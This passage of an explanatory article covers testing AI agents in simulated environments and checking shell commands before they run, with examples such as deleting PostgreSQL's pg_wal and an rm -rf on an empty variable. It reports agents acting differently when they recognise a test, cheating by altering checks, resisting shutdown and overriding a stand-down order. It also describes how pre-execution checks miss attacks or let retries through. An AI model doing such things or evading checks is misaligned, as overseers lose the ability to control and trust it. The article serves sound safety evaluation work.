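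Until somebody builds one, an administrator who wanted this kind of preview would have to train a model on their own server's behaviour, which means running hundreds of thousands of commands on a copy that they can reset after each one. But an administrator who has such a copy can run the command they are worried about on it and see the real result. The training could still be worthwhile for a honeypot, which may face thousands of intruders on the same invented machine.

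## Testing an agent in a simulated environment before it is deployed

A tester can try out an agent on an invented server, provided the server reacts to commands as a real one would.

A test of this kind has five steps:

1. The tester writes the task and the starting state, and decides which outcomes count as harm.
2. A language model simulates the tools and replies to each of the agent's commands.
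3. Software records every command and reply, along with any changes to the simulated state.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the record and rates the harm the agent's actions would have done.
5. The tester repeats the serious failures in an isolated environment.

In this order, the tester needs a real system only for the failures.

### ToolEmu

Ruan and others introduced the method in 2023 with ToolEmu, which used GPT-4 to simulate tools. According to the survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), ToolEmu had 144 test cases in nine categories of risk, and 36 toolkits containing 311 tools. One of the toolkits was a terminal.

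The users in these tests meant no harm, but their instructions left out something important. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) used ToolEmu to study whether agents are safer when they can quit a task. It describes the danger as an agent acting on an unwarranted assumption. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old backups without saying how old, and the agent might guess.

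ToolEmu had two simulators. The standard one imitated the tools under ordinary conditions. The adversarial one also used the test case's notes, which described what the instruction left out and which actions would be risky, to set up a situation in which the agent was more likely to fail. In the backup example, it might give the only intact backup the oldest date. The adversarial simulator finds weaknesses faster, but its failure rate does not estimate how often the agent would fail in real use.

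Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified to be real risks. The survey calls the other 31.2% a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of safe runs that a test wrongly marks as failures. Neither percentage accounts for the failures that ToolEmu missed.

According to the survey, testing takes about 15 minutes with ToolEmu and about eight hours with a real sandbox. Much of the eight hours was presumably spent on set-up that a tester could reuse for later runs. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the 68.8% figure is weak evidence about current simulators.

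### Petri and tests based on real sessions

Anthropic released the best-known successor, Petri, in October 2025. The tester writes a short "seed instruction" that describes what to look for. A model called the auditor then generates the agent's instructions, the user's messages and a simulated result for every tool call. A judge scores the session for deception, cooperation with harmful requests and other misbehaviour.

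Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops Petri.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) cautions that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could plausibly bring out a given behaviour, a largely arbitrary number. Petri is therefore more useful for comparing two agents than for estimating how often either would cause harm.

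OpenAI has tried to estimate how often a model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off recorded ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the rates with those after release. Over three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

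Testing a new model on recordings of an old one works less well for agents, because the new model may issue a command that the old one didn't, and the recording then contains no result for it. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the missing results.

### A disk full of database logs

Suppose a company wants an agent to handle alerts on its database servers, including alerts about full disks. The tester describes a server with a 100 GB disk, of which 97 GB is in use:

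| Files | Size | Safe to delete? |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, in `pg_wal` | 61 GB | No |
| Database tables | 22 GB | No |
| Application logs more than a year old | 6 GB | Yes |
| Downloaded package files | 2 GB | Yes |
| Operating system and programs | 6 GB | No |

The agent's task is to free at least 5 GB. It can do this safely by deleting the old application logs, but the largest files are in `pg_wal`. PostgreSQL, a common database system, records each change there before updating the tables, so that it can recover after a crash. PostgreSQL's developers renamed the directory from `pg_xlog` in version 10 because users had mistaken its contents for ordinary logs, deleted them and lost data.

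The starting state also includes the reason the files have piled up. Three weeks ago, someone switched off a second server that kept a copy of the database, and PostgreSQL is keeping every change until that server reconnects. The agent's instructions don't mention this. A careful administrator would find the cause and ask whether anyone still needs the second server.

The agent will probably begin with `df` and `du`, which reports how much space each directory uses. The simulator's figures have to add up to 97 GB. On a real server, listing `pg_wal` would print about 3,900 file names, since each file is normally 16 MB. A language model is likely to cut such a list short, so the software around it should generate the names from a separate record of the simulated server's state.

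Suppose the agent deletes everything in `pg_wal`. A real `rm` would print nothing, `df` would show over 60 GB free, and the database would probably keep answering queries for a while. The agent would report success, and a judge that read only the printed text might agree. But after a crash, PostgreSQL may not find the log it needs and may fail to start.

The tester should decide beforehand that removing any file from `pg_wal` by hand is a serious failure, and have a program check the recorded state changes for such deletions. Searching the commands for `rm` would miss files the agent deleted with `find -delete`.

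The program check matters because judges vary in quality. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a person rate 65 Petri sessions for signs that the agent knew it was in a test. Claude Opus 5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the person's, but the correlation for GPT-5.4 was only 0.25. The researchers did not check the judges' harm ratings against a person's.

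To reproduce a failure, the tester sets up PostgreSQL on a virtual machine with a similar but smaller disk, runs the agent's commands, cuts the power and tries to start the database again. The outcome depends on which files the agent deleted. If it deleted only old files that PostgreSQL was keeping for the second server, the failure is much milder, because the database will start normally, though the second server will need a fresh copy.

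Some commands may not work on the virtual machine because the simulator made up the file names in them, so the tester should also give the agent the original task there several times and see whether it targets `pg_wal` again.

### Twenty runs without a failure

If the agent leaves `pg_wal` alone in all 20 runs, its failure rate could still be fairly high. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of 20 clean runs is $(1-p)^{20}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

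$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

An agent that wiped the log in one run out of eight (12.5%) would pass this test about 7% of the time. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 clean runs, and below 0.1% about 3,000. Simulation makes 299 runs affordable. At 15 commands per run and four cents per GPT-5.6 Sol prediction, they cost about $180.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and applies only to this server and this wording of the task. A tester who wants to know how the agent handles full disks in general should vary the database, the sizes and the instructions.

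The bound also applies only to the simulated server. Suppose the simulator never creates a false failure but hides a share *m* of the real ones. Then

$$p_{\text{real}} = \frac{p_{\text{simulated}}}{1-m}$$

If *m* is one half, the 14% bound becomes 28%. If the simulator never shows a certain kind of failure, no number of runs will reveal it.

Even a perfect simulator can miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it.

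### Simulator errors that create or hide failures

In the disk-space test, the simulator could create a false failure by listing the files in `pg_wal` under names like `old-backup.log`. An agent would have good reason to delete them, but wouldn't make that mistake on a real server.

Simulator errors that hide an agent's failures are harder to spot. A language model was probably trained on many warnings about deleting these files, and it might include one in its simulated output. The agent would then stop, although the real `rm` gives no such warning. The simulator might also return "permission denied" when the agent does have permission. In both cases, the record would show a safe run.

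Williams and colleagues attributed a large error in one of their predictions mainly to the test environment. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. After release, the rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction. They separated the causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own recorded conversations, so that only the environment differed. With a perfect environment, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

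They suspect that the software producing the test replies differed from the software in ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. The case is therefore not direct evidence against simulated tools, but it does show that an unintended mismatch can hide most instances of a behaviour.

A tester can reduce errors in the simulation by having an ordinary program, rather than the language model, keep track of the state. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), each scenario lists the tools it needs, including ones for safe actions, risky actions and high-impact follow-up actions. Software then builds simulated versions of these tools, which update a state in memory and never run shell commands or contact real services. But someone has to define the possible actions in advance, which is much easier for a tool that sends emails than for a terminal that accepts any command.

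Another remedy is to test the simulator before testing any agents. *EnvSimBench* (2026) does this with answers that a program has verified. If a language model wrote the answers, the test would be circular, since the simulator and the answers could share the same mistakes.

Reproducing failures in an isolated environment rules out false alarms, but it can't find failures the simulation missed, because the tester never checks the runs that seemed safe. A random sample of those runs is worth repeating on the virtual machine too. If the agent deletes `pg_wal` more often there than in the simulation, the tester can roughly estimate how many failures the simulation misses.

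Better source material also helps. For their coding-agent tests, Williams and colleagues gave the simulator:

- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result
- the code as it was at the time, in a container where commands could run
- a searchable collection of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

They then showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation of a session and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this material and 49.5% when the simulator had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%.

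With the container, the shell is only partly simulated. Commands that need only local files can run for real, and the model predicts the output of the rest. This division also seems right for the disk-space test, where a virtual machine could run `df`, `du` and `rm` while a model simulated the company's monitoring service or the colleague who answers the agent's questions.

That result measures how believable the simulation is, not how accurately it matches real use. A more relevant finding is that rates of misbehaviour in these simulated sessions were similar to those in OpenAI's real internal use when the same model produced both.

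### Agents that recognise the test

An agent that recognises a test may be more careful than it would be in real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own sessions and asked whether each was a test or real use. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of sessions in each group of conventional tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

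An agent that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included explicit mentions of being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of sessions in the two groups of conventional alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the rate of unprompted mentions as a lower limit on how often an agent is aware of a test, and the ability to identify tests when asked as closer to an upper limit.

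They measure that ability with the "realism win rate". A copy of the tested model sees one simulated session and one real one and ranks them by realism, and the rate is how often it puts the simulated one first. If it couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%. Ordinary Petri sessions scored far lower:

| Agent | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
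| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

In critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next message or tool result, and a copy of the tested model points out what looks artificial. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy picks the more realistic version. The results in the table come from four drafts per turn, each revised twice.

Revising for realism takes computing time, and it also tends to pull the session away from what the tester wanted to examine, most of all with GPT-5.5. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques mentioned the specific aim of the test, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's.

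For coding agents, using the real software around the model also helps. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran agents inside products such as Claude Code, so the instructions and tool definitions were real and only the replies were simulated. On coding tasks, this raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21%, but Opus 4.8's only from 2% to 3%.

Some of the remaining clues that an agent is being tested come from the task itself. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In tests that asked an agent to fix a bug but included an impossible check, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario where an agent could prevent its own shutdown, the same material left the rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the material to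 the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* likewise attributes low realism to harmful scenarios and the unnatural structure of the conversations.

A full disk is an everyday problem, so the disk-space test should have less of this trouble, but the simulated environment can still reveal that it is a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues used the opening requests of 50 real coding sessions and compared each simulated session with the original. The best single method stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reported that simulated sessions were nearly indistinguishable from real ones on ordinary tasks, but its real sessions all came from the older Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may be better at telling the difference.

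It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what agents do. In Kissane and colleagues' impossible-check tests, the more realistic versions didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated by altering the checks. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' tests, harm scores rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. They also cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments, combined with fewer nudges to misbehave, reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing.

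The results are mixed partly because making a test more realistic also changes the situation. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station. In the ordinary version, it found falsified reports, alerted the regulator and later overrode an order to stand down. In the more realistic version, it raised a single alert through the approved channel. But in that version no emission limit had been broken and the plant manager was reachable, so GPT-5.5 may have behaved better only because it had less reason to act drastically. Anthropic saw a related problem with Petri 2.0, where some agents missed opportunities to misbehave when those opportunities were made less obvious.

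Agents also mistake real work for tests. Sonnet 4.5 confidently rated some of Kissane's real coding sessions as tests, and it remarked on being tested in about 1% of its replies to real harmful requests. An agent's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a test's results only to the extent that the suspicion is more common in tests than in real use.

In the disk-space test, an agent that doesn't know what `pg_wal` is for will probably delete it whether or not it suspects a test. An agent that suspects a test may look up the directory first, a step it might skip on a real server. A reproduced failure is therefore stronger evidence than a clean run. The tester can make the test harder to recognize by copying the directory layout of one of the company's own servers and mixing the test with routine jobs.

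### Training in simulation and working on real systems

Developers also use simulated environments to train agents. If such an agent then improves on real systems, some of what it learned in the simulation must have carried over. The Qwen team trained a 35-billion-parameter agent with reinforcement learning, using the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model to simulate its tools. It then tested the agent on two sets of multi-step tasks with real tools:

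| Training in simulation | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Uncontrolled | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Controlled | 36.1 | 33.8 |

In the controlled version, the simulator received instructions on how to respond at each turn, for example by returning occasional errors or only part of a result. The instructions also specified the final state a successful agent should reach. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the poor result of uncontrolled training to replies that weren't grounded in enough detail. That is plausible, but the instructions supplied both more detail and harder conditions, so the comparison doesn't show which helped.

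The quality of the simulator also mattered. In a separate experiment with office and computer tasks, training with Qwen-AgentWorld raised the agent's scores on two benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. Training with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, as the simulator resulted in scores of 66.7 and 47.8.

Habits can carry over too, including ones that suit only the simulation. The Qwen team trained one search agent on a simulated search engine that deliberately left the answers out of its result summaries, and another on a real search engine. The first agent went from opening 2.5 full pages per task to 4.0, while the second dropped from 2.5 to 1.5 because real summaries often contained the answer. Opening more pages was useful here, and the first agent scored higher. But an agent trained on a simulated shell that always warned before a destructive command might learn to rely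 on warnings that a real shell doesn't give.

These results are better evidence of an agent's skill than of its safety, because both sets of tasks in the table measure whether the agent completed the job. In the disk-space test, an agent that deleted `pg_wal` would pass a check for 5 GB of free space. A simulator can also improve an agent's average skill even if many of the simulator's replies are wrong, as long as enough are right for the agent to learn from. But an agent's safety may depend on what it does in a few rare situations, and a simulator built mostly from ordinary sessions was trained on few examples of those.

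To find out whether training in simulation makes agents safer, a developer would have to count harmful actions in an isolated environment before and after the training. The tasks would have to be like this one, where the harmful shortcut also completes the task.

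## Predicting the effect of a single command before running it

Even an agent that does well in testing will eventually propose a command on a real server that no test covered. A pre-execution check decides whether such a command may run. Many checks look only at the command's text, but a check could also use a simulated shell to predict what the command would change.

### How the loop works

When the agent proposes a command, the software around it holds the command back and sends it to the simulator with a description of the system state. The simulator returns a predicted execution record. A fixed rule, a second language model or a person checks the prediction. For example, a rule might block any deletion outside the project directory. Depending on the result, the software runs the command, rejects it and gives the agent the reason, or refers it to someone who can approve it. After a rejection,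 the agent can propose another command, which goes through the same check.

Researchers first tried this kind of prediction with agents that use websites. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) presents WebDreamer, in which a language model predicts the page that each possible click would lead to. The software scores the predicted pages and makes the click with the best score. Trying every click on the real site would be slow, and some clicks, such as placing an order, may be impossible to undo. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) reports that agents were bad at predicting how their actions would change a page, but made better decisions when they were given the effect. This is a good reason to use a separate model for the predictions.

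These agents still had to choose one of their candidate actions, even if all of them were bad. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), a judge can reject every candidate and give the agent the reasons so that it can try again.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses the loop to make computer-using agents safer. In one example, an agent setting up a Python project proposes changing the operating system's own version of Python. The change would get the project running, so a check that considers only the current step would probably allow it. But the package manager and other services depend on the old version, and repairing them might require reinstalling the system.

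SafePred uses a language model to predict what an action would change immediately, how it would affect the task in the longer term, and which of the operator's written policies it would violate. A rule turns the violations into a risk score. If every candidate action scores above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and tries again, up to a set number of times. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks. The benchmarks mainly test agents using browsers and desktop programs, often with hidden malicious instructions, so the result may not carry over to a server's command line.

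SafePred is a research prototype. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses three similar systems, all from 2026 research papers. It is unclear whether any commercial product predicts a command's effects before running it.

### Labelling a command without predicting its effect

A classifier sorts commands into classes such as safe and dangerous, without predicting what they would do. *Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures* (Notaro, Haeri and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for Huawei's cloud. Cloud companies often make administrators connect through a bastion host, a server that can inspect and block commands before they reach production machines. The classifier was a small version of BERT, an early language model. It learned Bash from 71,164 public scripts, then learned to assess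 risk by training on production commands, using labels that a rule-based system had assigned and experts had corrected.

The system from Notaro and colleagues labels each command SAFE, RISKY (it may do irreversible damage and needs higher privileges) or BLOCKED (it must never run). Small differences in the text can change the right label. For example, `time ls` lists a directory and reports how long that took, while `time kill -9 12345` stops a running process. Notaro and colleagues also warn that high accuracy can be misleading when dangerous commands are rare. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a program that labels everything SAFE is right 99% of the time.

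Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a newer classifier for commands from AI agents. Most of it is an ordinary program that scores four aspects of a command between 0 and 1 and combines them:

$$\text{score} = 0.3\,s_{\text{program}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{path}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{pattern}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{structure}}$$

The first three scores reflect what the program does, which files it touches and whether the command matches a known dangerous pattern. The last score covers structures that can hide a command's purpose. Reading a system file such as `/etc/os-release` scores low, while adding a line to `/etc/profile`, which runs when users log in, scores high. CARE allows commands that score below 0.15 and blocks those that score 0.35 or more. Between these thresholds, it blocks commands if there is strong evidence against them and sends the others to a language model. Only 23 of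 549 test commands reached the language model.

CARE detected 75.91% of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 0.91% of the safe ones. It took 2.32 milliseconds on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 26 seconds to predict one terminal reply with the official prompt. It therefore makes sense to run a classifier like CARE on every command and a simulator only on the uncertain ones.

Most of the dangerous test commands came from collections of attacks, so the detection rate is weak evidence of how well CARE detects honest mistakes. CARE also evaluates each command separately, using its text, the locations of the workspace and home directory, and some information about files, but not earlier events in the session. In Grigorev's case, its input would have included `terraform destroy` but not the fact that the agent had just replaced the state file.

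The language model could also be too lenient. Liu and colleagues had a model write 600 attack commands and ran them in an isolated environment. Without a check, 74.83% succeeded. CARE reduced this to 52.50%, or to 37.33% when it blocked uncertain commands instead of passing them to the language model. The same model wrote and judged the attacks, which may have made it more likely to accept them. A loop in which one model proposes commands, predicts their effects and approves them could have the same problem.

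### Whether prediction makes agents safer

Zhao and colleagues tested four models on office workflows under three conditions: without predictions, with an optional predictor the agent could consult, and with a gate that checked actions and sent risky ones back for revision. The safety score measures how well the agent stayed within limits on which tools it could use, which data it could read and where it could send information.

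| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, optional advice | Safety, gate | Completion, no prediction | Completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four models, but it used about 6.3 times as many tokens per task. Optional advice lowered the safety score for two of the models. In simulated household tasks, the gate raised the share of tasks confirmed as both successful and safe for only one model.

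Some of the improvement in the office workflows didn't depend on the predictions being right. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B, its safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has fewer chances to break rules, so the safety score for a pre-execution check is hard to interpret without the completion score.

The researchers also replaced the predictions with results from running each proposed action in an isolated environment. Qwen3.5-27B then scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as its 85.1 with predictions. Even an accurate result for one action didn't prevent violations later in the task. Accuracy may matter more on a command line, where a single command can cause all the harm.

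When the researchers tested the predictions separately, overall accuracy could look good because most actions were safe, even though the predictor missed many of the risky ones. Predictions also tended to be less accurate for actions further ahead. In one recorded session, an agent relied on a prediction of no risk and went ahead without checking anything else. A wrong prediction can therefore do more harm than no prediction if it replaces a check that the agent or a person would otherwise have made.

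*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) provides evidence from a task closer to the command line. It describes a 4-billion-parameter model that predicts what a machine-learning program will print, including error messages and final scores. This is meant to save computing time, since running one of these programs can mean training another model. The researchers trained the predictor on 497,056 recorded runs, most of which had failed. It receives the program's code, the installed packages and their versions, a summary of the data, and the time limit.

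The model's predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for a much larger, prompted DeepSeek model. But the new programs were for the same 17 tasks as the training programs. On three tasks absent from its training, the model was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the DeepSeek model. Trace2Env was also weaker on unfamiliar tasks, which are often the ones where a preview would be most useful.

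The model also estimates how likely its prediction is to be right, and Ko and colleagues found that more confident predictions were more accurate. Their software runs the program only when confidence is low. This reduced the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40%, with little change in the quality of the results.

That rule would be dangerous in a pre-execution check, because the commands with the least certain effects would go straight to the real system. Commands with low-confidence predictions should instead go to an isolated environment or a person. Even high confidence isn't enough to approve a destructive command, because a wrong prediction about `rm -rf` can lead to someone losing their files, while one about a machine-learning program usually just wastes some computing time.

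### A clean-up command with an empty variable

Build scripts often contain a line like this one, which empties the directory that holds the compiled files:

`rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`

`BUILD_DIR` is a variable that should contain the directory's path, and `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts. Suppose an agent runs the line in a new session where the variable has no value.

The shell replaces the variable with nothing, which leaves `/*`. It then replaces `/*` with the names of all non-hidden files and directories in the root directory, the top level of the file system. `rm` receives a list that begins with names like `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`. GNU's version of `rm` normally won't delete the root directory itself, but this doesn't help, because the list contains the directories inside it. If the agent is logged in as root, the command destroys the system. Otherwise it deletes whatever the agent's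 account is allowed to delete and prints errors for the rest.

In January 2015, bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* covered users' warnings about a mistake of this kind in Steam, Valve's games platform. According to CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files*, the cause appeared to be the line `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` in Steam's script, and those affected seemed to have moved Steam's directory or started the script with a reset option. One user said Steam had deleted everything he owned on the machine, including the contents of the 3 TB external drive that held his backups. PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux* quotes his account and adds that Valve had received "only a handful" of reports.

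A simulated shell that isn't given the value of `BUILD_DIR` has to guess it. Most scripts set the variable, so the model may well predict that the command prints nothing and empties an ordinary build directory. A rule against deletions outside the project would then allow the command, because all the predicted deletions are inside it. The model might instead warn that the variable could be empty, since that mistake is well known. But it would give the same warning on every machine where the variable is set correctly, and people would soon learn to ignore it.

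If the prompt states that `BUILD_DIR` has no value and lists the root directory, a capable model can probably predict that the command would delete files there. But software that can look up the variable hardly needs a model for this command. Running `printf '%s\n' "$BUILD_DIR"/*` in the same shell expands the argument in the same way and prints the resulting paths without deleting anything. A simple rule can then check whether every path is inside the project. This is safe here because the argument contains only a variable and a pattern. Some arguments contain commands, which the shell would run while expanding them.

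The lookup has to use the shell that will run the command, because a variable can have a value in one session and none in another. The software also has to run the command immediately after the lookup, or repeat the lookup before running it, in case something has changed.

The script's author can prevent the mistake by writing `"${BUILD_DIR:?}"/*`. *3.5.3 Shell Parameter Expansion*, a page of GNU's Bash manual, explains that if the variable is unset or empty, the shell prints an error and does not execute the command, and a script also stops at that point. *SC2115*, a documentation page for the shell script checker ShellCheck, recommends this change and uses the line from Steam as its example.

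| Value of `BUILD_DIR` | `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` | `rm -rf "${BUILD_DIR:?}"/*` |
|---|---|---|
| `/srv/app/build` | Empties the build directory | Empties the build directory |
| Not set | Deletes from the root directory | Stops with an error |
| Set but empty | Deletes from the root directory | Stops with an error |
| `/` | Deletes from the root directory | Deletes from the root directory |

The extra characters don't protect against a wrong value, such as `/` or `/home`. Checking the actual list of files would catch those too.

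### What no simulator can settle

Better models and fuller descriptions can reduce errors, but some questions can't be answered reliably before the command runs. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) treats several of these limits as fundamental and shows that attackers can make terminal world models predict wrongly.

A simulator may be right about most commands, but it can't always predict whether a program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this for every program and input. How long a program takes is also hard to predict, because it depends on the hardware and on what else the machine is doing. In Ko and colleagues' test, the predicted output matched for only 46.1% of the programs that ran out of time or were interrupted. An administrator can set a time limit on the real system, but stopping a command early may leave its changes incomplete.

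The order in which programs run can also affect the result. Suppose a script starts a backup and a clean-up job at the same time. The backup saves the files only if it reads them before the clean-up job deletes them. The operating system decides the order while the programs are running, and may decide differently next time. A simulator that predicts a successful backup has described only one possible outcome, and a single test in a virtual machine also shows only one. Ko and colleagues found programs in their own data that finished normally in one run and ran out of time in another.

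The effect of a command that contacts an outside service depends on that service's current state and rules. Railway has changed its rule for deleted volumes since the PocketOS case, so a model that learned the old rule would now be wrong.

Unknown software versions cause similar errors. Listing `pg_wal`, for example, fails with PostgreSQL 9.6, which still uses the directory's old name. The administrator can add the version number to the prompt, which is enough if the model has learned how that version behaves. If the version came out after the model's training, the prompt also needs the documentation.

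### Nine caught, one missed and fifty stopped

Even a fairly accurate check stops many harmless commands if harmful ones are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 10 would do harm. The check detects 90% of harmful commands and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way for real ones. The check catches 9 harmful commands, misses 1, and stops about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. The chance that a stopped command is really harmful is

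$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

About six out of seven stopped commands are therefore harmless, so a reviewer may start approving them without reading closely. If only one command in 10,000 is harmful, the same check stops more than 500 harmless commands for each harmful one it catches.

Liu and colleagues did this calculation for CARE, assuming that 1% of commands are dangerous. Applying the same assumption to two other checks from their test gives these results for 10,000 commands:

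| Check | Harmful commands caught | Harmful commands missed | Harmless commands stopped | Share of stopped commands that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| CARE | 76 | 24 | 90 | 46% |
| A language model as judge | 67 | 33 | 1,114 | 6% |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier | 82 | 18 | 4,544 | 2% |

Granite Guardian caught the most harmful commands of the three real checks, but it would also stop nearly half of all harmless ones, which few administrators would tolerate. IBM did not design Granite Guardian for shell commands, so the comparison is a little unfair.

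False alarms alone aren't a good reason to do without a check. In the invented example, there are about 5.5 false alarms for each harmful command caught. If a false alarm takes two minutes to review, reviewing them takes about 11 minutes for every harmful command stopped, compared with the 24 hours that Grigorev's platform was down.

The missed commands are more worrying, particularly because the loop lets the agent try again. Suppose the check misses each harmful command with a probability of 10%, and an agent that has met a refusal proposes two more harmful versions. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the three gets through is

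$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$$

The software should therefore count refusals and refer the task to a person after two or three, instead of letting the agent keep trying commands until one passes.

### Protection behind the check

Any check will miss some harmful commands, so the system needs protection that still works when the prediction is wrong. Liu and colleagues write that sandboxing, securing the host system and reviewing the agent's actions afterwards all remain necessary with CARE. These safeguards are also necessary with a simulator.

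The agent's permissions matter most. If the build agent uses an account that can change files only in the build directory, an empty `BUILD_DIR` causes many errors and may delete some compiled files. For cloud services, the equivalent is an access token that can't delete production resources. The token the agent used at PocketOS didn't have this limit.

Some jobs require permission to delete important things. For those, a dry run or a test on a snapshot gives better evidence than a simulator, and a person should approve the actual command. These requests should be few enough that the person can read each one properly. A simulator may still help by predicting an effect the reviewer hadn't considered, as long as the reviewer treats the prediction as a hint rather than proof that the command is safe.

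Finally, there have to be backups that the agent cannot delete, and someone has to test that they can be restored. The automated snapshots of Grigorev's database disappeared from his console along with the database. The Steam user had backups on an external drive, but the drive was connected and his account could write to it, so the command that deleted his files deleted the backups too.
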